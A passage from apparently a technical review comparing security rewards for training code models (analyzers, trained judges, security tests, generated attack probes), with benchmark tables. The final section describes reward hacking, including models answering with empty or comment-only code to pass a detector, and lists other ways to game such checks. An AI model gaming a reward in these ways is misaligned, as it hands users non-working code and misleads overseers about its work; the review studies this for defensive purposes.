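A direct check would be fairly easy. Researchers could run CWEval on the starting and final models of any recipe that publishes both, drawing many programs per task as Santos de Moura and colleagues did for commercial models. They would need to report both the joint rate and the share of working programs that are vulnerable, because the two can rise together. In the SecCodePLT+ runs, the joint rate of the 3B model nearly doubled while the detector flagged a larger share of its working code. In a stricter test, researchers would train one large model twice on the same repository tasks, once with the project's functional tests alone and once with security tests added, so that any difference in security could come only from the reward.

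## Can a static analyzer supply the missing signal?

Writing a security test for version A requires knowing the attack. A static analyzer applies the same rules to any program, so a training system can run it on every answer the model writes without preparing anything for each task. Several teams have added its results to the reward. How much this helps depends on how the analyzer finds flaws, which tasks the model trains on, and whether a flaw leaves a pattern in the code that a rule can match.

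### Tracing a name into a query

Many analyzers look for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous when an attacker controls its input. They report a flaw if no sanitizer, a step that makes the data harmless, lies on the path. Here is version A of the lookup as a short script that asks the user for the name:

```python
name = input("Name: ")
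name = name.strip()
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cur.execute(query)
```

The analysis goes as follows:

1. The analyzer parses the code and rewrites it so that each variable receives a value only once. This is called static single assignment form. The variable `name` becomes two variables, one for what the user typed and one for the trimmed text, so the tool can follow each value separately.
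2. Its rules list `input()` as a source, so it marks the typed text as untrusted.
3. It passes the mark along. Trimming only removes spaces at the ends, so the trimmed name is still untrusted, and so is the query that contains it.
4. Its rules list `cur.execute` as a sink. The untrusted query arrives there without passing a sanitizer, and the analyzer reports SQL injection, CWE-89.

In version B the name also reaches `cur.execute`, but it is passed separately from the fixed query. Under the rules this is a safeguard, so the analyzer reports nothing.

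The same method finds other weaknesses when the sink is different, such as command injection when the sink runs a shell command and server-side request forgery when it fetches a web address. It also finds leaks, where the source is a secret and the sink is a log file or a web page.

The original `find_user` function doesn't call `input()`. It receives the name as an argument, and nothing in the function shows whether that name comes from a stranger or from the programmer, so the tool's designers have to choose a rule. If they treat every argument as untrusted, the tool catches version A but also flags functions that only trusted code calls.

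### REAL's detector

Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector for REAL, partly because they found CodeQL ineffective on the SecCodePLT+ tasks. It covers 18 weakness types, including SQL and command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and missing authorization. Most of its checks trace data from source to sink.

The detector takes the order of statements into account, but it does not analyze a helper function separately for each call. If a program calls a query-building helper once with a constant and once with user input, the detector may merge the two calls and flag both. Yao and colleagues consider this precise enough for short, self-contained programs, and the reference solutions in their two security datasets average only 128 and 203 tokens.

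The detector errs on the side of reporting possible flaws, whereas CodeQL and Bandit put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The detector's approach is reasonable in training because a false alarm doesn't waste a developer's time, as it would in ordinary use. It only lowers the reward of one safe program, and the model can switch to another safe form that the detector recognizes. A missed flaw is worse because vulnerable code is then rewarded as if it were safe. False alarms do harm training when the detector flags every sensible solution to a task, because all the answers then get the same security score and the detector adds no signal.

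Yao and colleagues used this verdict and the share of functional tests passed as the reward for PPO. They trained on one server with eight GPUs, in batches of 256, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Besides the two security datasets, they used APPS+, which has 2,038 training and 519 test tasks. For APPS+, they replaced the security detector with MyPy, which checks type annotations in Python.

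### How REAL compares with imitation

The most informative baseline is supervised fine-tuning on the datasets' safe solutions. It uses the same tasks as REAL but needs a reference solution for each one. The table shows the share of test programs that passed the functional tests and triggered no detector reports.

| Test set and model size | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
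| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 3.7% | 45.7% | 39.6% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 11.0% | 45.7% | 60.4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 11.0% | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 20.0% | 55.3% | 69.4% |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 27.1% | 68.2% | 84.7% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 58.8% | 72.9% | 85.9% |

At 7B, REAL leads by 25 programs out of 164 on SecCodePLT+ and 11 out of 85 on SafeSQL. Supervised fine-tuning does better only for the smallest model, 0.5B, on SecCodePLT+. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce programs that the model already writes sometimes, and the untrained 0.5B model wrote only 6 programs out of 164 that met both conditions. Yao and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the model's limited capacity.

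None of the four earlier methods for secure code generation that were also tested brought the 7B model above 15 percent on SecCodePLT+, and all four did worse than the untrained model on SafeSQL. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeCoder and SVEN, which were trained on their own collections of secure code, while REAL and the fine-tuned baseline were trained on tasks like those in the test.

On SecCodePLT+, 86.6 percent of the fine-tuned 7B model's programs worked, against 75.6 percent of REAL's. The fine-tuned model still lost to REAL because the detector flagged almost half of its output, which is odd for a model trained to imitate safe reference solutions. Perhaps it learned the solutions' functionality but not their safeguards. Or perhaps the detector also flags some of the reference solutions, in which case part of REAL's lead comes from training against that detector. Running the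 detector on the reference solutions would settle the question, but Yao and colleagues don't report doing so.

In a second comparison, the datasets' security tests replaced the detector in the reward. The 7B model trained this way had a joint rate of 31.7 percent on SecCodePLT+, against 61.6 with the detector, and 76.5 percent on SafeSQL, against 85.9. The detector again graded both models, which favors the one trained on it. That can't explain the whole difference, though, because on SecCodePLT+ the model trained on security tests also wrote fewer working programs (63.4 against 75.6 percent).

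The two parts of the reward improved at different speeds. Yao and colleagues show the 0.5B model's answers to one SafeSQL task at three points in training. At first the model pastes the user's values into the query and joins two conditions with AND where the task calls for OR. Later it passes the values as parameters but still uses AND. By the end it uses OR and also converts the prices to numbers, which security didn't require because the values were already passed as parameters.

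On the maintainability tasks in APPS+, REAL raised the 7B model's joint rate from 10.8 to 62.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Just asking the model for maintainable code raised it to 16.0 percent. Type annotations are easy for an analyzer to check because they are either present or absent in the text.

### PurpCode: rules first, then reinforcement

In REAL, the model receives a verdict on its program but is never shown the rule it broke. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) starts by teaching the model the rules. It also trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

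In the first stage, rule learning, a model receives a coding request along with general safety guidelines and a description of the weaknesses that the request tends to provoke. For a request to load a YAML file, these notes would include an instruction to use the library's `safe_load` function instead of `load`. The model reasons through the rules and answers each request eight times. Liu and colleagues check the answers and keep one that passes. They then fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, replacing the detailed notes with a short safety reminder so that the model learns to recall the relevant rule itself.

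The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The analyzer, Amazon's CodeGuru, has 131 documented detectors for Python and is set to report problems of medium severity and above. On a security task, the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer contains code and CodeGuru reports nothing, and 0 if CodeGuru reports a problem. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because some of the requests are malicious. The training set has about 78,000 security samples and 46,000 ordinary coding samples. Functional tests score only the ordinary coding samples, so the reward doesn't check whether the answer to a security task does what the user asked.

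To make the security requests, Liu and colleagues collected about 92,000 Python snippets that might be vulnerable from a public vulnerability database, research datasets and a model they asked to break specific rules. CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in 7,288 of them, covering 90 CWE types. They then had a model turn these snippets into requests that would lead another model to write similar code.

The table follows a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model through both stages.

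| Benchmark | What counts as success | Untrained | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | No CodeGuru report | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Attacks by university teams | No CodeGuru report | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | No CodeQL report | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python | Working and secure | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Passes functional tests | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
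| MBPP+ | Passes functional tests | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

The improvement on CodeLMSec is encouraging because its grader, CodeQL, was not used in the reward. The model also did not become safer by refusing more requests. On 589 harmless coding requests that contain security terms, the share it answered with code that CodeGuru did not flag rose from 83.9 to 97.3 percent.

Training barely improved the score on CWEval, the only benchmark in the table that requires a program to both work and be secure. Every CWEval score that Liu and colleagues report is a multiple of 4 percent, which suggests 25 tasks. If so, the whole gain is one task, and the reinforcement stage added none. With so few tasks, a moderate real improvement could have gone unnoticed, but there is little reason to expect one because the reward never checks function and security on the same program.

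The same experiment shows that a model can pass nearly every scan and still produce little usable code. Liu and colleagues trained the same 14B model with SafeCoder, and CodeQL flagged nothing in 97.9 percent of its CodeLMSec answers, nearly the same as for PurpCode. But the SafeCoder model's CWEval score dropped to 20 percent, and it answered only 15 to 26 percent of the harmless requests in three tests of excessive refusal.

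The larger PurpCode-32B also beat several well-known models from mid-2025. On CodeLMSec it scored 94.8 percent, compared with 78.1 for the next best, Qwen3-32B, and 64.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison did not include CWEval.

### Security as one part of a quality score

Robeyns and Aitchison use analyzers more broadly. Their reward gives a weight of 0.2 to correct formatting, 0.3 to the share of tests passed and 0.5 to code quality. The quality part comes from a library that runs several analyzers and adds up their findings by severity. An informational note counts 0.5, a low-severity finding 1, a medium one 2.5, a high one 5 and a critical one 10. If W is the total, the quality score is

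```
r_quality = 1 / (1 + W)
```

A program without findings scores 1, a single low-severity finding halves the score, and a single critical one reduces it to 0.09.

Bandit supplies most of the security findings, and a custom check looks for packages with known vulnerabilities. Other analyzers report missing documentation, unused imports, overly complex functions and missing type annotations. All of these findings count toward the same total, so the model can improve its score without fixing any vulnerabilities. For example, a program with one medium security finding and five low-severity style findings has a W of 7.5 and a score of 0.12. Removing the security flaw raises the score to 0.17, while fixing only the style findings raises it to 0.29.

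Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems, with and without the quality part of the reward. For Qwen2.5 3B, the quality part raised the quality score from 0.77 to 0.88 and the share of tests passed from 0.57 to 0.69. Llama 3.2 3B gained less on both measures. OLMo 2 1B gained in quality, but its share of tests passed fell from 0.31 to 0.22. In 159 blind comparisons, people preferred the output of the quality-trained Qwen model 78.6 percent of the time.

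This is good evidence that the model learned to write tidier code, since the preferences came from people rather than the analyzers. It is not evidence about security, because the raters chose the program "of higher quality" and the results do not separate security findings from the rest.

### What the analyzer needs from the training run

An analyzer has to keep up with training, which can produce thousands of answers at a time. Liu and colleagues first started a separate process for each answer, but the analyzer's start-up time slowed training unacceptably. They now pack many programs into each request as if they were files of a single project, with a similar number of lines in each package. CodeGuru can then scan thousands of programs in under a minute, which is fast enough for the 14B model, since one training step took about ten minutes on average. The library by Robeyns and Aitchison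 takes well under a second per answer.

These timings are for short programs. Neither team trained on patches to large repositories, where a path from source to sink can run through many files and the analyzer may have to process the whole project for each answer.

The code must also be valid. An analyzer that cannot parse a program usually reports nothing, and a careless reward counts that as secure. The pilot study *SecureCodeRL* illustrates the problem. Before training, it ran three open models on competition problems and checked their programs with Bandit and a simple pattern search:

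| Model | No security findings | Valid syntax | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 99.7% | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.3% | 83.4% | 14.3% |

The model that wrote the most broken programs had the best security score. *SecureCodeRL* used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a reward weighted 0.6 for function and 0.4 for the result of a Bandit scan. Because so few programs passed a test, the functional part gave partial credit for valid syntax, for running without an error and for printing any output. In the final evaluation, on 20 problems per model, one of the trained variants wrote valid Python only 15 percent of the time and still counted as 100 percent secure.

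Bandit flagged nothing in that evaluation, so three of the four models had an average reward of 0.40, the amount the security part gives for a clean scan. The best variant passed at least one test on one of the 20 problems. *SecureCodeRL* presents these results as a check that the training pipeline works, and they don't show whether the penalty would make code safer.

A security term needs tasks for which the model writes both flagged and unflagged programs, and competition problems seldom provide them. Liu and colleagues compensate by adjusting how many requests they draw at each training step. They count a request as useful if its answers receive differing rewards, and divide the number of useful requests they want by the share of previous requests that were useful. If half were useful last time, the next step draws twice the number wanted. This made training steps about 12 percent faster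 than an existing method that samples repeatedly until it has enough useful requests.

### Flaws that leave nothing to match

Even a fast analyzer running on suitable tasks finds only the weaknesses its rules cover. REAL's detector handles 18 weakness types and the confirmed snippets behind PurpCode cover 90, while MITRE's catalogue had 943 entries when Liu and colleagues counted. Some of those entries concern hardware, so no tool for source code could cover them all.

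Combining tools helps less than one might expect. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 security analyzers from research published up to the end of 2024. Together they can detect 161 CWE types, but most focus on a few well-known ones, such as injection and memory errors. Of these analyzers, 99 support C or C++ and 86 support Java, but only 6 support Python, the language of most of the training tasks described here. Commercial tools such as CodeGuru fill part of this gap.

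Hermann and colleagues also found that the vulnerabilities these analyzers detect are rarely exploitable, and that the analyzers' developers mostly tested them on small benchmarks they had built themselves. A model in training may therefore earn much of its security reward by removing warnings about flaws that no attacker could have used. One of the most common findings in PurpCode's seed code is a file that the program may fail to close after an error. Closing the file is good practice, but an attacker can seldom do much with one left open.

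Vulnerabilities caused by a missing check are harder to detect. The web page described earlier, which shows an invoice to anyone who has its link, is an example. Suppose it passes the invoice number from the URL to the database through a parameterized query. An analyzer looking for SQL injection traces the number to the database, recognizes the safeguard and correctly reports nothing. But no line checks whether the invoice belongs to the visitor, and whether the page needs that check depends on who is allowed to see invoices.

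A rule can catch an omission if the missing code should always be there. CodeGuru, for example, reports network connections without a time limit, because nearly every connection should have one. But a page that shows a public price list needs no ownership check, so a rule that required one everywhere would flag a lot of safe code. REAL's list of weaknesses includes missing and incorrect authorization, but Yao and colleagues don't break their results down by type, so it is unclear whether the gains extend to these.

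Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) measured how much general-purpose analyzers miss in *SPLASH*. They had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks, most of them from SecCodePLT, the benchmark that REAL's team extended. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 failed a security test. They ran Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder on the programs and counted only warnings about the kind of weakness each task involves. The analyzers gave such a warning on 15 percent of the insecure programs and 12 percent of the secure ones.

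A reward based on these tools would barely distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. If a program earns 1 for a clean scan and 0 otherwise, insecure programs average 0.85 and secure ones 0.88. If this score and the functional score each make up half of the reward, secure code gains an average advantage of 0.015 from the scan. Insecure code offsets that if it passes the tests three percentage points more often.

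The averages could hide a better signal within individual tasks, which is what matters for GRPO. Rahman and colleagues also tested this. From each set of six programs that a model had written for one task, they kept those that passed the functional tests, then looked at the sets that still included both secure and insecure programs. Picking the program with the fewest warnings gave a secure one 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for a random pick.

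REAL's detector flags far more code on SecCodePLT tasks than the general tools Bandit and Semgrep do. Its rules target the weaknesses in that benchmark, so it may well catch many flaws that those tools miss, but it may also flag many safe programs.

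## Can a trained judge or a security test do better than an analyzer?

A language model trained to recognize vulnerable code might notice weaknesses that no analyzer rule covers, such as the missing ownership check on the invoice page. A security test attacks the program and observes the result. Researchers have used both as training rewards. The judges make many mistakes and have brought modest gains. In an experiment that compared all three methods, executed attacks outperformed both an analyzer and a judge.

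### SecCoderX: tasks built from known vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues built SecCoderX because they found analyzers too slow, too narrow and often unable to process code that doesn't compile. They started from collections that other researchers had assembled to train vulnerability detectors. An entry comes from a security fix on GitHub and contains the code before the fix, the code after it and a CWE number. It doesn't contain a request that would lead someone to write such code, and reinforcement learning needs requests. SecCoderX creates them in two steps:

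1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a vulnerable snippet and describes several software projects in which a developer might need similar code. It describes ten projects per snippet for weaknesses with fewer than 1,000 vulnerable samples, and five for the others.
2. For each weakness, Wu and colleagues draw up to 1,000 of these descriptions and assign each a random language: C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python. The model then writes a coding task that is likely to lead a programmer into the weakness. Its instructions forbid it to ask for unsafe code or to hint at the flaw.

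This produced the roughly 24,000 tasks mentioned earlier, which cover 24 weakness types. Each task keeps its CWE number for the judge to use later.

One example starts from a C function that reads a directory name from a configuration file. Its weakness is CWE-59, in which a program follows a link to a file it should not reach. The model used this snippet to derive tasks for a build system, a deployment tool and a music program. The build-system task asks for a function that creates a directory and rejects any path outside the workspace, so a careless answer could overlook a link. The music-program task asks which paths in a list exist and are directories. A vulnerable answer to that is hard to imagine because the function doesn't open or write any files, so a difference between two verdicts on such a task is mostly noise.

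### How the judge learns

The judge starts as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and goes through two stages of training:

- **Imitation.** GPT-4.1 writes analyses of about 37,000 labeled code samples. An analysis describes what the code does, lists the weaknesses it might have and checks them one by one. The judge learns to reproduce these analyses and the verdicts.
- **Reinforcement.** The judge examines code from R2Vul, another labeled collection, and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

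The judge receives the task's CWE number along with each program it scores, so it can look for one named weakness instead of every possible flaw.

Wu and colleagues tested the judge on four collections. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, averaged 59.4 percent. Its recall, the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, was 81.2 percent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 67.9, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4.1 and 65.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the CWE number, the judge's F1 dropped to 64.0.

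The published recall figures are consistent with test sets in which about half of the programs are vulnerable. On such a set, a judge that calls every program vulnerable has a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of about 67, so an F1 of 67.9 is only slightly better. The share of safe programs that a trained judge flags is more informative, and it can be calculated from the judge's precision and recall.

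| Test set | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 81% | 80% |
| ProSec | 89% | 68% |
| SVEN | 84% | 61% |
| R2Vul | 71% | 26% |

On PrimeVul, a set of C and C++ functions, the judge does barely better than chance. It does best on R2Vul, where it was trained on other examples from the same collection. ProSec is probably the closest to the code the judge scores when it serves as a reward, because a language model wrote its programs.

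### What a precision of 59 percent means for a reward

At a precision of 59.4 percent, about 41 of every 100 programs the judge flags are safe. That figure holds only when half of the programs are vulnerable. If the model improves until 80 percent of its programs are safe, and the judge performs as it does on ProSec, the judge will flag 89 percent of the vulnerable programs and 68 percent of the safe ones. About three quarters of its penalties will then fall on safe code.

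A model can still learn from this reward. At the ProSec rates, a safe program gets a clean verdict 32 percent of the time and a vulnerable one 11 percent, a difference of 21 points. The general-purpose analyzers that Rahman and colleagues tested gave secure programs an advantage of only 3 points, although on other tasks. Random errors by the judge slow learning, but they average out over many thousands of answers, and the 21-point difference remains. Consistent errors do more harm, because the model learns to avoid a safe way of opening a file if the judge always flags it, and to use an unsafe way if the judge always passes it.

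An example from Wu and colleagues shows that a judge can reach the correct verdict with a wrong analysis. The untrained Qwen3-8B labeled a C++ function with an out-of-bounds write as safe, while the trained judge labeled it as vulnerable. According to the judge's analysis, the function writes to memory before checking the batch number, but in the code the check comes first. The check allows negative batch numbers, which looks like a more plausible flaw, but the analysis doesn't mention them. The second training stage rewards only the verdict, so a response with an analysis like this still gets the full reward.

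### What SecCoderX achieved

The reward described earlier depends on the judge's verdict, the new program's format, and the program's resemblance to the untrained model's answer, but not on any tests. Wu and colleagues report the share of safe programs, a functional score between 0 and 1, and the effective safety rate, which averages the functional scores but counts every unsafe program as 0.

For the four answers to the lookup task (version A twice, B and C), the effective safety rate is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1/3)/4, or 33 percent, while the joint rate is 25 percent. The effective safety rate is higher because version C gets a third of a point for the one test it passes.

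Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's effective safety rate rose from 32.5 to 35.8 percent on average over CWEval and CyberSecEval, alongside the rise in safe programs reported earlier, from 47.6 to 54.0 percent. The effective safety rate rose 3.4 points before rounding, a relative gain of about 10 percent. The results differ between the two benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Safe | Functional score | Effective safety rate |
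|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval | 61.5% → 69.4% | 54.3% → 56.5% | 32.0% → 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CyberSecEval | 64.5% → 73.6% | 36.3% → 38.6% | 21.0% → 25.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% |

Most of the gain comes from CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash estimates from the code how well a program works. CWEval runs tests instead. On its 119 tasks, training raised the Qwen model's number of safe programs from 40 to 46, but the effective safety rate, which also counts how well the programs work, rose by the equivalent of fewer than two fully working programs.

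CodeLlama's effective safety rate on CWEval fell, even though the model wrote one more safe program and its functional score rose. This can happen when the functional gains come from unsafe programs and the safe ones work less well than before. The drop is about one program, so it could be due to chance, as could the Qwen model's small gain on the same benchmark.

Training did not damage ordinary coding ability. The Qwen model's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent with one attempt per problem.

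One published before-and-after pair shows the kind of change the judge's reward produces. The task is to write a C function that appends a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit. The untrained model measured the string, reserved enough memory and used `strcpy`, which copies until it reaches the end of the string. The trained model copied a fixed number of characters. Wu and colleagues call the first version vulnerable because the string could grow between the measurement and the copy, which can happen only in unusual circumstances. Both versions also reject a string exactly as long as the limit, although the task excludes only longer ones, and a reward without tests gives the model no reason to correct this error.

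### SRCode: rewards on single tokens

SecCoderX gives each program one score, and every token shares it. Quan and colleagues argue that this dilutes the signal, because a safeguard may be only a few tokens in a long program. Their method, SRCode, asks a much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to mark the tokens that implement a safeguard and to say whether the program as a whole is vulnerable. The reward for token t_j is

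```
r(t_j) = r_orig(t_j) + r_plus(t_j) + r_minus(t_j)

r_plus(t_j)  = α             if t_j is in T, otherwise 0
r_minus(t_j) = r_global / L  if the program is vulnerable, otherwise 0
```

T is the set of marked tokens and L is the number of tokens in the program. The first term, r_orig, comes from a separate reward model. The penalty r_global is negative and depends on the number and severity of the flaws the teacher finds. Quan and colleagues set both α and the maximum size of the penalty to 0.2.

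Suppose version B of the lookup function has 40 tokens, and the teacher marks the five that make up the placeholder and the separate argument. Each of those five gets an extra 0.2, and the other 35 get nothing extra. If version A also has 40 tokens and a total penalty of −0.2, each of its tokens gets −0.005. The penalty is spread evenly because a vulnerability is often something missing, such as the ownership check on the invoice page, which can't be traced to any single token.

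PPO then estimates each token's advantage by adding up how far the rewards from that token onward exceeded the value network's prediction, giving later rewards less weight. The tokens just before the placeholder therefore also get some credit for it.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's joint rate on CWEval rose from 28.9 to 38.5 percent in C and C++, and from 45.0 to 54.2 percent in Python. These gains include the effect of the preceding fine-tuning on vulnerabilities. The C and C++ gain appears to be five tasks out of 52. The share of code without CodeQL warnings on CodeLMSec rose from 75.9 to 88.7 percent. General coding ability stayed level or improved slightly.

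The token rewards seem to account for much of this. They raised the C and C++ joint rate from 30.8 to 38.5 percent for the fine-tuned model, and from 26.9 to 34.6 percent for a model that had skipped fine-tuning. Removing them also removes the teacher's verdicts, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model benefits from rewards on particular tokens or from a stronger judge. Giving the teacher's verdict as one score per program would separate these explanations, but Quan and colleagues don't report that experiment.

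They acknowledge that the method depends on the teacher's security knowledge and that PPO's limit on the size of each update can cut off the strongest token signals. The gains varied by model. On the C and C++ tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 25.0 to 32.7 percent, while the 3B Qwen model improved only from 21.2 to 23.1 percent, which is probably a gain of one task.

### Security tests as a reward

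A security test doesn't need a judge to interpret the code, but Yao and colleagues preferred their detector for REAL, arguing that tests cover few cases and take too much work to write for every problem. Their model trained on security tests had a lower joint rate than the one trained on the detector when the detector graded both.

Security tests look better when the same figures are compared with those of the 7B model trained on functional tests alone. On SafeSQL, training on functional tests alone had lowered the joint rate to 3.5 percent, while the model trained with security tests reached 76.5 percent. Since the detector wasn't used to train that model, this is good evidence that security tests can prevent the decline. On SecCodePLT+, security tests added little: the joint rate was 31.7 percent with them and 28.7 percent without. Either these tests are too weak to teach much, or the detector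 flags many programs that would withstand the attacks. Yao and colleagues don't report how the two models do on the security tests themselves, which would help show which explanation is right.

### Counterexamples: attacks generated for each task

Someone still has to write the security tests. Le and colleagues automate this in FALCON, a system that searches for a counterexample, meaning a concrete input on which the program visibly behaves insecurely. It works in four steps:

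1. **Attack.** A language model reads the task and the new code and writes short scripts, called probes. Each probe calls the code with one hostile input. The probe doesn't state what the correct result would be.
2. **Check the probe.** Software rejects any probe that replaces the function it is supposed to attack, or that performs the dangerous operation itself and then reports it. After the run, the recorded calls must show that the program under test caused the suspicious behavior. On SusVibes, these checks rejected 11.4 percent of 24,515 probes.
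3. **Run.** The probe runs in an isolated environment that records inputs, return values, errors and side effects. The environment intercepts system commands and network connections and records what the program tried to do.
4. **Reach a verdict.** A program that crashes from a memory error counts as insecure. Otherwise, 21 fixed detectors look for signs of an exploited weakness in the record. A language model decides the remaining cases from the record, without seeing the code.

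A probe for version A could pass `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name. The SQL detector flags a query that contains the attacker's text when no parameter carries it, so it would flag version A but not version B, which passes the text as a parameter. Version D returns early when the name contains the word OR, so this probe doesn't expose it. Almost any other name with a quotation mark would, because the detector checks the query and doesn't require that rows leak.

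Judging a record of what happened is easier than judging source code. Le and colleagues compared several verifiers on CWEval, using code from three models and inputs with known outcomes.

| Verifier | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the code | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the record | 100% | 24% |
| FALCON's crash check and fixed detectors | 97% | 2% |

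The complete verifier, which used GPT-5.2 only for undecided cases, cost about 7 percent as much as having GPT-5.2 read all the source code. These accuracy figures assume that someone has already found the right attack, because the benchmark supplied the inputs.

Finding the attack is harder. GPT-5.4 exposed a flaw in its own code in 20 percent of the tasks when it used a single probe per task. It exposed one in 40 percent when asked for 10 to 20 probes, and the rate was still rising. Telling the attacker the correct weakness type made no difference, and a wrong type made it less effective, but SecCoderX's judge improved when it knew the type.

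### Repairing code at run time

Le and colleagues first used counterexamples as feedback, without any training. FALCON attacks the program and returns any violation to the coding model, which revises its code for up to five rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini on CWEval, this raised the joint rate from 61.3 to 86.6 percent. Feedback from CodeQL raised it by 6.7 points, and feedback from a model that read the source code did not raise it.

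When Le and colleagues also let the attacker write complete security tests with expected results, the joint rate fell by 1.7 points. They attribute this kind of failure to the attacker having to both invent a hostile input and know the correct response. FALCON leaves working out the correct response to the verifier.

The gains were much smaller on whole projects. On SusVibes, the average share of tasks that passed the security criterion across three agent frameworks rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 went from 20.3 to 25.3 percent. About three quarters of its solutions still failed, so the probes evidently miss many of the attacks that matter in a large project.

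### Attacks as a training reward

Le and colleagues then used FALCON as a reward in GRPO, weighting functional tests and security equally. To save computation, they had Qwen3-8B write one fixed set of probes for each task in advance, after reading the untrained model's solutions. Training used only the crash check and the fixed detectors. A program kept its security reward unless a probe showed a violation.

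REAL's detector is designed the opposite way, to flag a safe program rather than miss a flaw. Le and colleagues feared that repeated false alarms would make the model write overdefensive code that works less well.

The models were trained on SecCodePLT+ and graded on its held-out tasks with the benchmark's functional and security tests. The trained judge is SecCodePRM, a model that scores code security, and the analyzer is the one from REAL. Each configuration ran three times.

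| Security part of the reward | Joint rate, 3B model | Joint rate, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Analyzer and judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Executed attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks plus either the analyzer or the judge | 52.0–57.3% | 70.9–77.3% |

Attacks beat the analyzer by more than 10 points at both sizes, and the judge did worst. Combining the analyzer with the judge didn't help, but combining either with attacks did. The analyzer and the judge can flag possible problems in code that no attack reaches, while the violations that attacks find are rarely false alarms.

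The grader and the winning reward both run the program, which biases the comparison toward that reward, though less than in Yao and colleagues' comparison. The security reward did not use the grader's tests, and a failed security test is closer to what an attacker can do than a warning about the code. But Le and colleagues did not try human-written security tests as a reward, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse the generated probes are. They also warn that a fixed set of probes may encourage the model to defend only against those.

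### How the signals compare

The table separates security tests written in advance from attacks that a model generates, because they place different demands on the task.

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Typical error | What it needs from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Low for short programs | Weaknesses that its rules describe | Misses flaws without a pattern; flags unfamiliar safeguards | Code that the tool can parse or, for some tools, compile |
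| Trained judge | A model must analyze every program | Potentially any weakness, including omissions | Flags much safe code; passes some vulnerable code | The program; SecCoderX also supplies the likely weakness type |
| Written security tests | Cheap to run, expensive to write | Only the attacks in the tests | Pass code that fails against another attack | A known attack and a fixed way to call the program |
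| Generated attacks | Model calls to write probes, plus isolated runs | Whatever the attacker model thinks of | Miss flaws that no probe reaches | Code that runs, and a description of what it should do |

Executed attacks can also miss the flaw in the invoice page. A probe can request another customer's invoice and record that the page displays it, but FALCON's authorization detector reports a violation only if the task identifies that visitor as unauthorized. If the task doesn't specify who may see an invoice, the recorded behavior matches what the user asked for. A trained judge could at least guess from the word "invoice" that access should be restricted.

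## How can a model game a security reward, and which reward formulas prevent it?

Analyzers, judges and generated attacks all misclassify some programs. The same checker scores many thousands of programs during training, and if it reliably gives a good score to one kind of useless or vulnerable program, reinforcement learning makes that kind more common, even though the model has no intent to cheat. The damage may extend beyond code, since Rajan cites earlier work in which reward hacking learned in coding environments led to broader misalignment, with the model departing from its developers' aims elsewhere too.

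A program can earn a security reward it doesn't deserve by having almost no code, leaving out the risky feature, containing a flaw the checker doesn't cover, including a comment that disables the checker, or misleading a model that reads it. Near-empty code is the only one of these tricks that a training team reports having seen directly.

### Empty code and missing features

Yao and colleagues saw a model game a security reward in early experiments for REAL, on coding tasks from Meta's PurpleLlama project. They rewarded the model only for passing their detector, and it learned to answer with empty code or only comments, which contain nothing to flag. They don't say how often this happened, but they do report how using the detector's reward alone affected models on their own datasets, with the rest of the training unchanged. The last column of the table shows the share of programs that passed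 the detector but failed the functional tests, calculated from the published rates.

| Test set and model | Working | Secure, by the detector | Secure but not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 13% → 7% | 36% → 93% | 32% → 85% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28% → 16% | 34% → 90% | 23% → 78% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 30% → 34% | 39% → 84% | 28% → 55% |
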